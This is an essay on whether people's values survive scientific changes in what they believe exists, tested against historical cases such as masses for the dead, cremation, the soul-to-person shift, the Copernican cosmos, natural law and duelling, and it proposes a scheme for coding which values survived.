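Whether a value keeps its verdicts depends a good deal on what science discovers about its object. In a *reduction*, the object turns out to consist of something else. Heat turned out to be the disordered motion of particles, but it is still true that fires are hot. In an *elimination*, the object turns out not to exist. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, but they now explain it by oxidation and hold that phlogiston never existed.

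The distinction is harder to apply than these examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes an early dispute about the philosopher Richard Rorty, who had compared sensations to discarded entities. On one interpretation, Rorty meant that talk about sensations denotes brain states, much as talk about Zeus's thunderbolts denotes electrical discharges. But if "Zeus's thunderbolts" denotes electrical discharges, the thunderbolts were real and the Greeks were wrong only about what caused them. That sounds like a reduction, and the interpretation left people wondering how elimination differed from it.

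In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stephen Stich gave up his earlier argument that beliefs and desires might not exist. He had come to think that the argument depended on a theory of *reference*, the relation between a word and what it names. On a descriptive theory, a word names whatever fits most of what its users believe about it, so if their beliefs are wrong enough, it names nothing. On a causal theory, a word names whatever its users were in contact with when they introduced it, even if they were badly mistaken about what that was.

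Whether the villager's value survived depends on what "soul" referred to. If it means something immaterial that outlives the body, modern science does not recognise such a thing, and her value lost its object. But if "soul" always named whatever in people thinks, feels and chooses, then souls exist, they consist of brain activity, and she was worrying about her neighbour's mind all along. We could not determine from the parish records which theory of reference to use.

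A better theory of reference might not settle the matter either. In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich examine arguments that start from an account of reference, conclude that a word does or doesn't refer, and then draw a conclusion about something else, such as what exists. They contend that people who argue this way leave a crucial step undefended. Stich suspected that the choice between "there was never any such thing" and "it wasn't what we thought" might depend partly on social factors and the personalities of the people involved.

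David Lewis was more relaxed about the choice. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he defines values roughly as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and admits that nothing may meet all the expectations people have of a value. Strictly speaking, a name belongs only to something that fits it perfectly, but loosely speaking, it can go to something that fits well enough. Lewis thought that how to respond was mainly a matter of temperament. One could announce that philosophy had discovered a terrible secret, but he preferred to say calmly that value, like simultaneity after Einstein, is not quite what some people took it to be.

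Smith's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), from the same symposium, leaves room for a similar response. Smith thinks morality needs certain principles of reason. If those principles turn out not to be valid, every judgment that an act is right is strictly false, but we could still conclude that "rightness isn't everything we thought it was" and revise the concept.

There must be some limit to how much a value can change and still count as the same value. Prinzing distinguishes negotiable features of a concept, which we can give up while still talking about the same thing, from non-negotiable ones. People could deny that God spoke to Moses on Mount Sinai and still be talking about God, but probably not if they denied that God created the universe.

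Whether a value about souls is still the same value after the discovery that minds are mortal seems to depend on the value. Someone who wants her neighbour to be at peace with himself can accept a mortal mind as close enough to a soul, but someone who wants him in heaven can't, because a mortal mind doesn't survive death. The same discovery can therefore reduce the object of one value to a mortal mind and eliminate the object of another.

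### The rescue principle is advice

Yudkowsky's rescue principle is about what people *should* do when an object they value turns out to consist of something else. In his main example, people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, and wouldn't be satisfied with only feeling warm. Then scientists prove that heat is disordered motion. Imagining particles bumping into each other doesn't give anyone a pleasant feeling of warmth, however fast the particles move.

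Yudkowsky recommends that people who learn that heat is moving particles attach their old feelings about heat to those particles, and go on preferring a warm summer to a cold winter. He reasons that valuable things can consist of parts, so people still have the thing they wanted. Without this reasoning, they might despair and say that the universe contains no heat, only particles that fool our nerves.

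Arbital states that this is a normative principle, not a descriptive theory. It also grants that the alternative is coherent. Someone who had stopped caring about warmth and someone who valued the motion of particles would both be consistent. The argument appeals to the intuitions of a confused person who could still reach either position. Since both outcomes are coherent, it remains an open question which one people in the past reached.

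The essay doesn't advise rescuing everything. People once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and some of them might have concluded that caloric was what made warmth good. When caloric turned out not to exist, it would have been silly for them to look for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity, instead of going back to the feelings about warmth that they had before they adopted the theory. Someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants, and then stops believing in God, can likewise despair, look for the nearest thing to a God, or go back to the feelings that came before the theory. Yudkowsky finds going back the most appealing.

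Going back in this way makes values harder to count, because the belief that caloric is good has gone while the love of warmth remains. A historian would conclude that everything survived if they listed only the feeling, or that nothing did if they listed only the theory. Both belong on the list if people at the time expressed both. Theories can be real values as much as feelings can, and the essay notes that some of the values we prize most are explicit theories. For example, babies aren't born believing that all sapient beings should have rights, and people may have reached that belief partly through factual mistakes, such as the idea that God created all souls equal.

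### Were the lost values ever real?

The stronger version of the robustness claim counts only values that survive ontology change as real. This makes it true by definition, so it gives no information about history. In one exchange, a critic described to the defender a robot that values only pleasure and then learns that nobody in its universe has experiences or ever could. The defender agreed that the universe would be worthless to the robot, but saw no problem because the robot's values hadn't changed. A value can apparently survive in this sense even if it gives every possible outcome a score of zero and can never again guide a choice.

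The best defense of the definition is that the lost items were only means to deeper ends. A man who stops catching a bus because the route has closed hasn't changed his goals. The defender argued similarly that a believer who values things *because God says to* values them only instrumentally. If prayers for the dead were a way of feeling close to them, someone who gives up the prayers but keeps the photographs may have lost very little.

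This is a claim about what people wanted, and it is probably true of some religious practices. But it needs evidence besides the fact that the practice disappeared, and people's behavior while they still believed would be a good source. Someone who wants a thing only as a means should be willing to swap it for another means that works equally well. If people paid for prayers only to comfort the bereaved, we would not expect anyone to have left money for prayers to continue long after all the mourners were dead, but some medieval donors paid for prayers in perpetuity.

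Researchers could also test the claim on living people. The defender proposed that real values are the main predictor of what an apostate will go on to pursue, so researchers could ask believers what they want from their faith, record the answers, and see whether those who later lose it pursue the same things in other ways. They would need to record the answers first, because a deeper goal named only afterwards can be vague enough to fit any outcome. "A sense of purpose", for instance, could describe what either a monk or a trade unionist pursues.

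### Words that outlive their objects, and objects that outlive their words

Elizabeth Anscombe's essay *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) describes a value that seems to have survived because its vocabulary did. Anscombe argued that the special moral sense of "ought" came from a conception of ethics as divine law, which Christians took from the Torah. Without belief in a lawgiver, she thought, the word kept its force but lost its meaning. She compared this to keeping the notion of a criminal after criminal courts had been abolished and forgotten. She wanted philosophers to drop the moral "ought" if they could, and to call an action "unjust" or "untruthful" instead of "morally wrong". Alasdair MacIntyre later made a similar comparison with taboo.

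Most moral verdicts have survived the loss of belief in a divine lawgiver, since people who don't believe in divine law still say that one ought not to murder. Anscombe denied that anything still supports the word "ought." Prinzing gives a more hopeful example, in which Ivan believes that God's decrees determine what is right and then becomes an atheist. At first Ivan concludes that nothing is right or wrong. Later he notices that most of his moral beliefs could rest on other facts, such as facts about which social arrangements nobody could reasonably reject. If Ivan is correct, he has reinterpreted his value, whereas on Anscombe's view he has only found a new excuse to keep using the old word.

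Science may not have caused the decline of the law conception of ethics. Anscombe thought that Protestants had largely abandoned it at the Reformation. They still believed that God had given a law, but they held that its purpose was to show people that they could not obey it.

Bernard Williams was interested in what happens to more specific words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* credits him with introducing the phrase "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thick concepts, such as treachery, describe and evaluate at once. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* gives the example of accusing someone of infidelity, which is a criticism the accuser has to withdraw if the person didn't go back on any agreement. Such judgments can therefore be true or false, and Williams thought that people who grow up with a thick concept can know that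 some judgments using it are true.

Williams then argued that reflection can destroy this knowledge. People who ask whether they should live by their inherited concepts often stop using them, and the more abstract ideas that replace them, such as rightness, don't supply the same kind of knowledge. People can lose the knowledge without discovering that their old judgments were false, because they have lost the concepts they used to make those judgments.

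A value can disappear this way even though the things it applied to still exist. People still do everything that "unchaste" used to describe, but fewer of them think it is wrong. Such a disappearance is a failed reinterpretation, and belongs in a count of what ontology change did to values, only if the value's holders also gave up an ontology on which it rested.

Survivorship bias can also distort the measurement of overlap between the old and new versions of a single value when concepts have been lost. A modern historian who lists cases in modern words is likely to leave out those that only an old word, such as "sacrilege", picked out. The old and new values are most likely to differ on those cases, so the overlap will look too high.

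### A coding scheme

A historian counting survivors can start by asking whether a value's holders gave up the ontology it rested on. If they didn't, the value was never exposed and is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the survival rate. If they did, its code depends on how many of the old verdicts remain and whether the new justification supports them.

Reinterpretation and relabelling are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose a family gives up Christianity but still fasts for the forty days of Lent, and now says it fasts for health. If the family would move the fast to October, or drop it on a doctor's advice, health is probably the real reason. If the family insists on those forty days, it has kept the practice and changed the label.

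| Code | What happened | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Holders changed their account of the object but value it as before, with nearly all the old verdicts | Warmth, after caloric | Survived |
| Reinterpreted | Holders restated the value, and the new justification supports most of the old verdicts | Ivan's morality, if his new grounds hold up | Survived |
| Relabelled | The word remains but most verdicts changed, or the practice remains but the new justification doesn't explain it | The Lenten fast that can't move to October | Failed if only the word remains; count both ways if the practice does |
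| Narrowed | The new justification supports some of the old verdicts, but not most | Concern for a neighbour's soul, on the narrow reading | Failed, with a note of the share kept |
| Abandoned | Few or none of the old verdicts remain | Shortening a father's time in purgatory, among people who stopped believing in it | Failed |
| Never exposed | Holders kept the old ontology, or the value never rested on it | Concern for a neighbour's soul, among people who still believe in souls | Leave out |

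## What happened to values tied to souls and cosmic order?

If science destroys values, the damage should be easiest to find where science removed the thing people valued, such as souls or an ordered cosmos. Europeans once spent fortunes on the welfare of souls, and many thought their rank and duties belonged to the same order as the planets. Physics and biology no longer use either idea. Many of the values that rested on these ideas did disappear, but science caused fewer of these losses than people often assume. Some values disappeared because doctrine changed or a government fell, while nearly everyone still believed in souls.

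### Masses for the dead

Catholics hold that many souls must pass through purgatory, a state of painful purification, before they reach heaven, and that the living can shorten a soul's stay there with prayers and masses. Pammer (1994), in *Modeling Religion*, found bequests in Upper Austria that would have paid for nearly 20,000 masses for one person. The practice presupposed that souls outlive bodies, that purgatory exists, and that the living can help the souls there.

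English Protestants rejected purgatory but still believed in the soul. In 1547 Parliament dissolved the chantries, which existed to say masses for the dead. Christian History Institute's *Destroying the Monasteries* explains that they held large amounts of property. Copernicus had published only four years earlier, and the dispute was about doctrine and money, not astronomy. Guinn-Chipman points out that the Crown would have struggled to justify the closures theologically if it had not first challenged purgatory. In 1536 the imperial ambassador, Eustace Chapuys, had called the new legislation on purgatory the "newest and most strange to the people", especially to those whose ancestors had left foundations.

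Historians disagree about how many of them changed their minds. Fincham and Tyacke, in *Religious Change and the Laity in England*, describe the very influential view of Eamon Duffy, whose *The Stripping of the Altars* (1992) argues that the government forced the Reformation on an unwilling people. The Catholic Herald, which is not a neutral source, credits Duffy with showing that the English Church was "immensely vigorous" just before the Reformation. If Duffy is right, many people lost their masses but kept the belief behind them, so under the coding rules their value was never exposed. Those whom the preachers persuaded did abandon that value, but neither group should be included in a count of science's effects.

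The chantries are also an exception to the rule that abandoned values leave poor records. A government has good reason to list property it wants to confiscate, and the Crown surveyed the chantries before and after the act. According to *The Reformation*, the records of these surveys, which date from 1546 and 1548, show what the chantries were like in their last years.

Provence looks more like a place where people simply stopped believing. Michel Vovelle's *Piété baroque et déchristianisation en Provence au XVIIIe siècle* (1973) draws on thousands of eighteenth-century wills. According to the *Introduction* to a volume on spiritual wills (Barralis, Marchal and Wagner, 2013), one part of the study used nearly 2,000 wills of notables that the local courts had registered. Vovelle counted religious clauses, including requests for masses, gifts to the Church, and appeals to the Virgin and the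 saints, and he recorded the weight of the funeral candles. About four in five notables asked for masses in the first half of the century, but only about half did by the 1780s.

The language of wills changed even more. Blanc (2023) reuses Vovelle's data in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* and finds that 13% of wills opened in secular language in the 1690s and more than 80% did on the eve of the Revolution. Early testators typically wrote that they hoped to join the saints and angels in heaven through Christ's death. By the 1780s most wills had only a single clause commending the soul to God, and some described death as a tribute owed to Nature. Requests for perpetual masses fell sharply in the mid-18th century.

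The same shift appears in Anjou, in western France. Twenty-seven students there examined more than 9,000 wills using Vovelle's method, and *Codicille aux testaments angevins au XVIIIe siècle* (Haudrère, 2011) reports the results.

| Anjou wills | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commend the soul to God | 96% (1700–1710) | 76% (1750–1760) | 51% (1780–1790) |
| Ask heavenly intercessors for help | 60% (1700–1710) | – | 25% (1780–1789) |
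| Average number of masses requested | 72 (1710–1740) | 54 (1740–1770) | 32 (1770–1790) |

Wills are awkward evidence because the poorest people seldom made them and a notary's own piety could influence the wording. Lawyers might also have started writing plainer documents for reasons unrelated to religion. To test for this, Pammer counted ornamental legal phrases separately from religious ones in the wills of 2,828 people who died in Upper Austria between 1695 and 1820. The legal phrases changed much less, so a general taste for plainness can't explain most of the decline in religious phrases. That decline was fastest in the 1780s, when Emperor Joseph II was reforming the Church.

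Pammer doubts that the reforms caused it. Two thirds of the testators whose ages are known were over 60, and people of that age seldom change their religion, so Pammer thinks that a generation with different attitudes, formed around 1750, was reaching old age and dying. This would fit the earlier suspicion that populations mostly change their values by replacement, without anyone reinterpreting them. But it is hard to reconcile with Pammer's finding that a testator's age made no difference. If one generation was replacing another, the oldest testators in any decade should have been the most attached to the old ways.

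Scholars have explained the French figures in several ways. Vovelle thought people were leaving Christianity. Barralis and colleagues say more recent historians instead see a shift from communal practice to a more individual and inward piety. Philippe Ariès suggested that testators had come to trust their families and now told them their spiritual wishes aloud. For the diocese of Auxerre, *Une déchristianisation provinciale au XVIIIe siècle* (1991) assigns the largest role to Jansenism, a severe Catholic movement that the local bishop supported. Blanc suspects a backlash against a Church that had a monopoly on faith and close ties to an absolute monarchy. None of these explanations treats science as the main cause.

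The starting date also matters. Hoffman (1981), in *Pious Bequests in Wills*, found that French pious bequests rose through the seventeenth century at every level of wealth, and took this as a sign of growing support for the Counter-Reformation, the Catholic revival in response to Protestantism. Delumeau, in *Déchristianisation ou nouveau modèle*, argues that the great age of Christianization in the West was the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, not the Middle Ages. Vovelle's figures therefore begin near a peak. Someone who started counting in 1600 would see the demand for masses rise before it fell, and might take the fall for a return to normal.

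The decline in French masses is hard to code because the wills don't show why a testator requested fewer masses or none. A testator who had stopped believing in purgatory had abandoned the value, but one who still believed in it and thought forty masses excessive, or told a daughter to arrange them, was never exposed. If Ariès was right, some of the decline is only a fall in the probability of detecting the value. Austria gives another reason for caution, because Jansenists there refused private masses altogether, while other reforming Catholics accepted masses for the dead in principle and objected only to the huge numbers.

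One part of the practice, leaving something to charity, survives even among people who don't believe in purgatory. A quarter of the Anjou wills included a charitable bequest, most often grain or bread, and Haudrère finds donors stating plainly that they wanted the poor to pray for their souls in return. A notary in Candé left a hospital 1,000 livres and a furnished bed with six sheets, and wanted a copper plaque in its chapel to remind the patients to pray for him. People who believe in no afterlife still leave money to hospitals, and they can explain why. Their reason supports most of what the old one required, though not the prayers, so this counts as reinterpreted.

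### The buried body

Christians long preferred to bury the body whole, in the hope that God would raise it. Theologians never made resurrection depend on the state of the corpse, and Augustine assured readers that God could restore Christians left unburied after the sack of Rome. Ordinary people seem to have been less certain. To make hanging more frightening, the British Parliament ordered in 1752 that murderers' bodies be dissected by surgeons or hung in chains.

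Science did bear on the belief in bodily resurrection. If a body is a collection of particles, and particles pass from corpses into grass, cattle and other people, it isn't obvious which particles God should give back to whom. Augustine had raised a version of this puzzle long before modern science, when he asked who would get back the flesh that a starving man had eaten from another. In 1675 the chemist Robert Boyle used the new theory of matter to defend resurrection, though the theory might have made the puzzle harder to answer. He argued that living bodies replace their particles all the time without becoming different bodies, and that if a chemist can recover a metal from compounds that disguise it completely, God should find it no harder to recover the matter of a body.

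The Catholic Church banned cremation in 1886, when Italian freethinkers and Freemasons were promoting it partly to annoy the Church. In 1963 it lifted the ban, except for Catholics who chose cremation as a denial of Christian teaching, on the grounds that fire neither harms the soul nor prevents God from remaking the body. It still recommends burial, and in 2016 it told Catholics not to scatter the ashes. Catholics who choose cremation under these rules have changed a practice without giving up the belief behind it, so their hope of resurrection is classified as never exposed.

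In 1960 Americans cremated fewer than 4% of their dead. The National Funeral Directors Association projected a rate of 63.4% for 2025, and in Britain the rate is about four in five. Cremation is cheaper than burial and the rules have changed, so the rise can't be attributed to disbelief alone. People who no longer expect a resurrection have abandoned the duty to keep the body whole for it. They would still be appalled if a crematorium gave them the wrong ashes, but that feeling probably never depended on resurrection.

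### From soul to person

Masses and burials are peripheral. The best argument for continuity concerns what people thought a human being was. In *Naturalization of the Soul* (2000) and *The Rise and Fall of Soul and Self* (2006), Raymond Martin and John Barresi trace how philosophers came to assign the soul's former roles to the self or the mind. The turning point is John Locke's chapter on personal identity, added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694.

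Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. He held that the same person extends as far back as the same consciousness does, so the presence or absence of the soul changes nothing that matters about the person. If a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the result would be the prince. Someone alive today who had the soul of a Greek at Troy, but no consciousness of anything the Greek did, would not be the same person as the Greek.

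Locke's concept of a person is about as close as history comes to de Blanc's function $\phi$. Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning one for assigning actions and their merit. He wanted it partly to explain how God could justly punish people at the Last Judgment, but it later let philosophers do without souls. Many verdicts could then be carried over from souls to persons. We still hold people responsible for what they did, care what will happen to us next year, and think it matters that a stranger is someone and not something. Where people had based these verdicts on the soul, the verdicts count as reinterpreted.

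The argument that values were lost starts from moral judgments that did not survive the shift from souls to consciousness. A newborn baby, a philosopher and a man with severe dementia each have one soul, of equal worth, but consciousness comes in degrees, so basing moral worth on it can leave newborns and people with severe dementia less protected. Locke accepted that a man who had permanently lost all memory of an action was no longer the person who did it. The same shift gives animals more protection. Most Christians denied that animals had immortal souls, but it is hard to deny that a dog is conscious, and by 1789 Jeremy Bentham was arguing that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer.

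The largest loss was the priority given to salvation. Because a soul had an eternity ahead of it, its fate after death outweighed any comfort in this life, and people could in good conscience let a neighbour suffer, or make him suffer, to save him from hell. Concern for persons includes no equivalent priority. People who stopped believing in an afterlife gave up the pursuit of salvation but still valued treating their neighbours decently. Saying that concern for souls became concern for persons accounts for this decent treatment but omits salvation, which Vovelle's testators were paying for.

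In Martin and Barresi's account, the unified self that replaced the soul also broke up, in the twentieth century, as different disciplines each took up a part of it. If concern for souls did move to the self, it may have moved to a concept that was just as vulnerable.

### The universe loses its upstairs

The medieval cosmos was a finite hierarchy that rose from the dark, heavy, imperfect earth to the perfection of the stars. *From the Closed World to the Infinite Universe* (Koyré, 1957) treats the destruction of that cosmos as the central event of the scientific revolution. The universe that replaced it is indefinite or infinite, and all its parts obey the same laws and have the same rank. Scientists stopped explaining things by perfection, harmony, meaning or aim. Koyré calls the result "the divorce of the world of value and the world of facts".

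Koyré tells this story through a few great thinkers, so it is evidence of what became possible to think, not of what most people thought. It is still the clearest case of science removing something people had valued, though the popular version is wrong about what they valued.

Danielson (2001), in *The Great Copernican Cliché*, argues that the popular story of Copernicus humiliating humanity by moving it out of the center of the universe confuses being at the center with being important. Singham (2007), in *The Copernican myths*, sets out Danielson's evidence. Medieval writers thought of the center as the bottom, where heavy and filthy things collected, and Dante put hell in the middle of the earth. Moving the earth up among the planets was therefore a promotion. The embarrassment was that the sun now occupied the lowest place. Danielson (2009), in a chapter excerpted as *Dennis R. Danielson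 on Heliocentrism as a Promotion*, describes how Copernicus dealt with this by recasting the center as a throne room from which a kingly sun could govern its subjects.

Singham dates the demotion story to about 1650 and suggests that people who had come to see the center as a place of honor assumed everyone always had. Azaroff (2008), in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, objects that Singham leaves out facts that support the traditional version. But the medieval remarks about filth are hard to reconcile with that version.

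The correction matters for the count because people usually cite the demotion story as an example of survival, in which humanity lost its place of honor but went on valuing itself. If the center was never a place of honor, then moving the earth didn't test whether human dignity could survive such a loss, and the case shouldn't count as a survival. Danielson adds that people who tell the story seem rather pleased by it, since it flatters modern scientific humans for having outgrown their ancestors' vanity.

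Copernicus did threaten the idea that holiness lay *up*. Kuhn, whom Singham quotes, lists the difficulties. If the earth is a planet, it can't be a sink of iniquity from which people long to rise to the pure heavens, and an infinite universe has no place for God's throne. Christians mostly responded by deciding that heaven was not a location. They kept praying, repenting and hoping for heaven, and the new understanding supported nearly all of this, so the hope of heaven counts as reinterpreted. Defenders of the robustness claim would do well to use this example more, because science changed the ontology and the people involved noticed and adjusted.

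### Rank, kings and eclipses

Arthur Lovejoy's *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) traces an idea from Plato to the eighteenth century. On this view, every kind of thing that could exist does exist, and the kinds shade into each other along a single scale from the lowest matter through plants, animals, humans and angels towards God. Moralists concluded that everyone should keep to their own place, and that a man who wanted to be an angel, or a servant who wanted to be a master, was trying to disrupt this order.

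Lovejoy found that the chain of being was most popular in the eighteenth century, long after Copernicus and decades after Newton. The new physics had ended the ranking of the heavens but not the ranking of living things, and discoveries made with microscopes even seemed to fill gaps at the lower end of the scale. In 1757 Soame Jenyns still used the chain to argue that the poor should stay poor and ignorant. Samuel Johnson harshly criticized Jenyns's book in a review, arguing in part that a scale without gaps can never be full because there is room for infinitely many more links between any two. Naturalists later finished discrediting the chain. Georges Cuvier showed that species had gone extinct and sorted animals into four separate branches, and Darwin replaced the single scale with a branching tree.

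Among people who accepted this, the duty to keep one's place in the chain had lost its basis. Many abandoned it. Others kept the ranking and found a new justification for it. As early as 1799, the English physician Charles White was measuring skulls and limbs to arrange human races in a "regular gradation". Nineteenth-century race science continued to rank races after belief in the chain had gone. This is relabelling, because the ranking survived without support from the new evidence, and it shows that the survival of a value can be harmful.

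Kingship had been justified by the same picture. James I told Parliament in 1610 that kings were like God, like fathers of families and like the head of a body, all of which ruled by nature. Heliocentrism didn't weaken this view, since Copernicus had described the sun as a king ruling the planets, and Louis XIV later took the sun as his emblem. The divine right of kings is dead in Europe, but civil war, revolution and political argument ended it, with little help from science. When Locke attacked the natural authority of kings in 1689, he also appealed to nature, reasoning that creatures of the same species and rank, with the same faculties, ought to be equal. He kept the premise that nature assigns ranks but concluded that all humans share the same one.

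In imperial China, a theory associated with the Han scholar Dong Zhongshu held that Heaven used eclipses, floods and other anomalies to warn rulers of their faults. After a solar eclipse in 178 BCE, Emperor Wen took the blame in an edict and asked his subjects to tell him where he had gone wrong. People valued a ruler's willingness to accept correction, and this practice presupposed that the eclipse was a message.

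Chinese astronomers predicted eclipses, with growing though imperfect accuracy, for well over a thousand years while rituals continued to treat them as warnings to the emperor. Prediction ought to have discredited this belief, because it showed that eclipses occur on schedule whoever rules. But when a predicted eclipse failed to appear, officials could congratulate the emperor on the virtue that had prevented it. The Kangxi emperor, who studied European astronomy with Jesuits in the late seventeenth century, accepted that people could calculate eclipses in advance and held that rulers should examine themselves anyway.

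Kangxi's case is hard to classify. If he thought an eclipse was only a convenient occasion for self-criticism, any other date would have served, and his case resembles that of the family whose Lenten fast can't move to October. If he still believed that Heaven spoke through eclipses, even predictable ones, then astronomy never put his value to the test. The court's eclipse rituals ended when the dynasty fell in 1912. Modern Chinese who think a government should answer for a flood can point to the state of the dykes, which supports the old judgment about floods but not the one about eclipses.

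### Natural purposes and the word "natural"

Aristotle explained a falling stone and a growing acorn by the ends they were moving towards, and medieval moralists derived duties from such ends. They argued that lending money at interest perverted it, because money existed for exchange, and that contraception perverted sex, because sex existed for procreation. Physicists dropped purposes from their explanations in the seventeenth century, and in the nineteenth Darwin showed how organs could come to look designed for a purpose without a designer.

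The rule about contraception gives a rare chance to see whether conduct followed. French clergy in the eighteenth century taught that marriage was for having children and that withdrawal was a sin. Blanc uses family trees from a genealogy website to show that French fertility began to fall around 1760, a century before the rest of Europe. In less than forty years the average fell to about three and a half children per woman, while English women were still having almost six. Fertility fell later in regions where more priests refused the oath of loyalty to the revolutionary state in 1791. Blanc takes these refusals as a sign of local devotion. A refusal rate ten percentage points higher went with a delay of more than ten years.

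Subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the great Enlightenment reference work, are the closest proxy for scientific ideas in these data. Fertility fell earlier where there were more subscribers, but the link was less than half as strong as the link with the priests. Blanc doubts that the Enlightenment mattered much, since it also spread through England and Scotland. The couples who limited births had probably stopped listening to the priest without forming any opinion about final causes, so the ban on contraception lost its authority for them before they faced any scientific challenge to it.

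Defenders of continuity can point to natural law, the idea that nature or reason shows everyone how to live. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote that natural law would keep some validity even if, unthinkably, there were no God, and it later supplied much of the language of human rights. The Catholic Church still relied on it when Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on contraception in 1968. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), John Finnis rebuilt the theory on basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship, which he considers self-evident and does not derive from any account of natural purposes. Since Finnis also defends most of the traditional Catholic moral positions, there is a strong case for counting his version as reinterpreted, at least for readers who find the new foundation convincing.

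People have appealed to nature to defend nearly every position. Jenyns used it to justify keeping the poor in their place, and Locke used it to deny that anyone had a natural superior. Hardly any natural lawyer now condemns ordinary interest on a loan, although that was once among the tradition's firmest verdicts. A historian who follows the phrase "natural law" across four centuries will see a value that survived, but the verdicts on rank and lending suggest that people mostly applied an old label to new values.

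Something similar seems to have happened with the preference for natural food. In 2004, Paul Rozin and colleagues asked Americans whether they preferred natural foods, and most did, commonly because they thought them healthier. Many still preferred the natural version when told to assume that it and the artificial one were equally healthy, or even chemically identical, so health can't have been the whole reason. Perhaps these people still half believe that things have a proper way of coming into being, though few of them would defend that as a scientific claim.

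## What happened to values tied to honor and ritual purity?

English gentlemen stopped duelling in the nineteenth century, and India outlawed untouchability in 1950, though the practice continues. Most people now find both customs irrational, but that doesn't show that they declined because people came to understand the world better. Nobody ever showed that honor was unreal in the way that chemists showed phlogiston was, and it is hard to name a discovery that should have ended belief in caste pollution.

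### What the duel required

For a duellist, honor meant his standing among his equals, which he could lose by letting an insult pass. The European duel grew out of judicial combat, in which a prince allowed two men of rank to settle a lawsuit by fighting. Appiah (2012), in *The Life of Honor*, describes how English aristocrats took up a private version in the sixteenth century, which used Italian rules and didn't require the prince's permission.

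*The Code of Honor* (1838), a set of dueling rules by John Lyde Wilson, a former governor of South Carolina, told a man who had been insulted in company to keep quiet at the time and then ask a friend to act as his second. The second carried a polite note asking for an explanation, and the seconds on both sides tried to make peace. If they failed, the two men met with pistols at ten to twenty paces. The duel ended as soon as either man was hit. If both missed and the insult wasn't grave, the seconds could declare honor satisfied, and the opponents shook hands. Wilson thought that at least nine duels in ten happened because the seconds didn't know their job.

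A man who would neither apologise nor fight risked "posting", a public notice of his conduct, after which other gentlemen could ignore his challenges. The code applied only among equals, so a gentleman could decline to fight someone he considered beneath him. But refusing also insulted that man's second, who then had to offer to fight in his place. Under an Irish code of 1777, which graded offences and which Wilson added as an appendix, a verbal apology alone could not make up for a blow. The offender could beg pardon while handing the injured man a cane to use on the offender's back, or the two could exchange shots.

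Wilson appealed to nature in defense of all this, observing that even plants fight one another for room. His more serious argument was that slander could cost a man his friends and his income, and that the courts gave him no remedy. That argument did not depend on any belief that physics or biology later overturned.

### Three centuries of good arguments

In *The Honor Code* (2010) and a later lecture, Appiah shows that the objections to duelling were very old by the time it ended, which suggests that it did not end because people discovered what was wrong with it. The Church had condemned judicial combat by the ninth century, and in 1563 the Council of Trent blamed the devil for the duel. Royal ministers such as Francis Bacon disliked duelling because it defied the king. Enlightenment critics pointed out that the result of a duel has nothing to do with who was in the wrong. By Voltaire's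 time it was a truism that reason, religion and the law all forbade duelling.

Gentlemen went on duelling anyway. The Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829, while he was prime minister. Dolphin explains in *Gentlemanly Satisfaction* that Lord Winchilsea had publicly accused Wellington of plotting to destroy the Protestant constitution by letting Catholics sit in Parliament. Winchilsea fired into the air and then apologised. The Irish code had banned firing into the air, on the grounds that a man with no real quarrel shouldn't be duelling.

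English duelling had died out about a generation later. Appiah draws on the historian V. G. Kiernan, who argued that the class that fought duels was losing power to businessmen and officials, who saw the duel as one more aristocratic pretension. Duelling also spread down the social scale. In 1614 Bacon had predicted that men of birth would give it up once barber-surgeons and butchers took to it. In 1859 the politician Richard Cobden recalled that the upper classes had come to despise it when linen drapers' assistants started fighting duels on Sunday mornings. Ridicule also helped end the practice. In 1852 two members of Parliament shared the only cab from the station and then fought what is often called the last duel in England, and *The Times* made fun of them.

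On this account, gentlemen still cared about honor, but the fear of looking contemptible that had once made them fight duels now made them refuse. Appiah tells a similar story about foot-binding in China. Critics had objected to the pain for centuries, but elite families abandoned the practice within about a generation, after reformers such as Kang Youwei came to see it as a national disgrace. Appiah said in an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, *In Defence of Honour*, that he was surprised that new arguments mattered so little.

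Two reviewers had doubts about the role of honor. One, writing for the Carnegie Council, objected that Appiah's book too often reduces honor to a concern for reputation, as when Chinese reformers worry about what foreigners think. Appiah maintains that the reformer Kang shared the standard by which foreigners judged China, and so was ashamed as well as embarrassed. The other, writing in New Humanist, saw the campaigns against duelling and foot-binding as parts of a wider attack on aristocracy. If that is right, honor may have been less of a cause than it seems. Neither objection implies a larger role for science.

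Under the coding rules, duelling therefore counts as never exposed, because the practice died without its adherents giving up an ontology on which it rested. Duelling is also very well documented. Many chivalric tales have been lost, but duelling left rulebooks, some printed small enough to fit in a pistol case.

### Did dignity replace honor or extend it?

The sociologist Peter Berger argued in "On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor" (1970) that modern people had exchanged honor for dignity. In a society based on honor, a man's rank is part of who he is, so an insult to his rank injures him. Modern people tend to think of their true selves as what lies behind their social roles. Berger described dignity as belonging to "the intrinsic humanity divested of all socially imposed roles or norms" (quoted in Herrman, *Teaching Honor and Dignity*).

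This makes the decline of honor look rather like an ontology change, since it involves a new idea of what a person is. But Berger did not think the idea came from science. According to the summary of his argument in *The Grammar of Honour and Revenge* (Aase 2013), people in older societies were born into their positions, while people in modern societies mostly achieve theirs and so no longer need honor to distinguish inherited positions.

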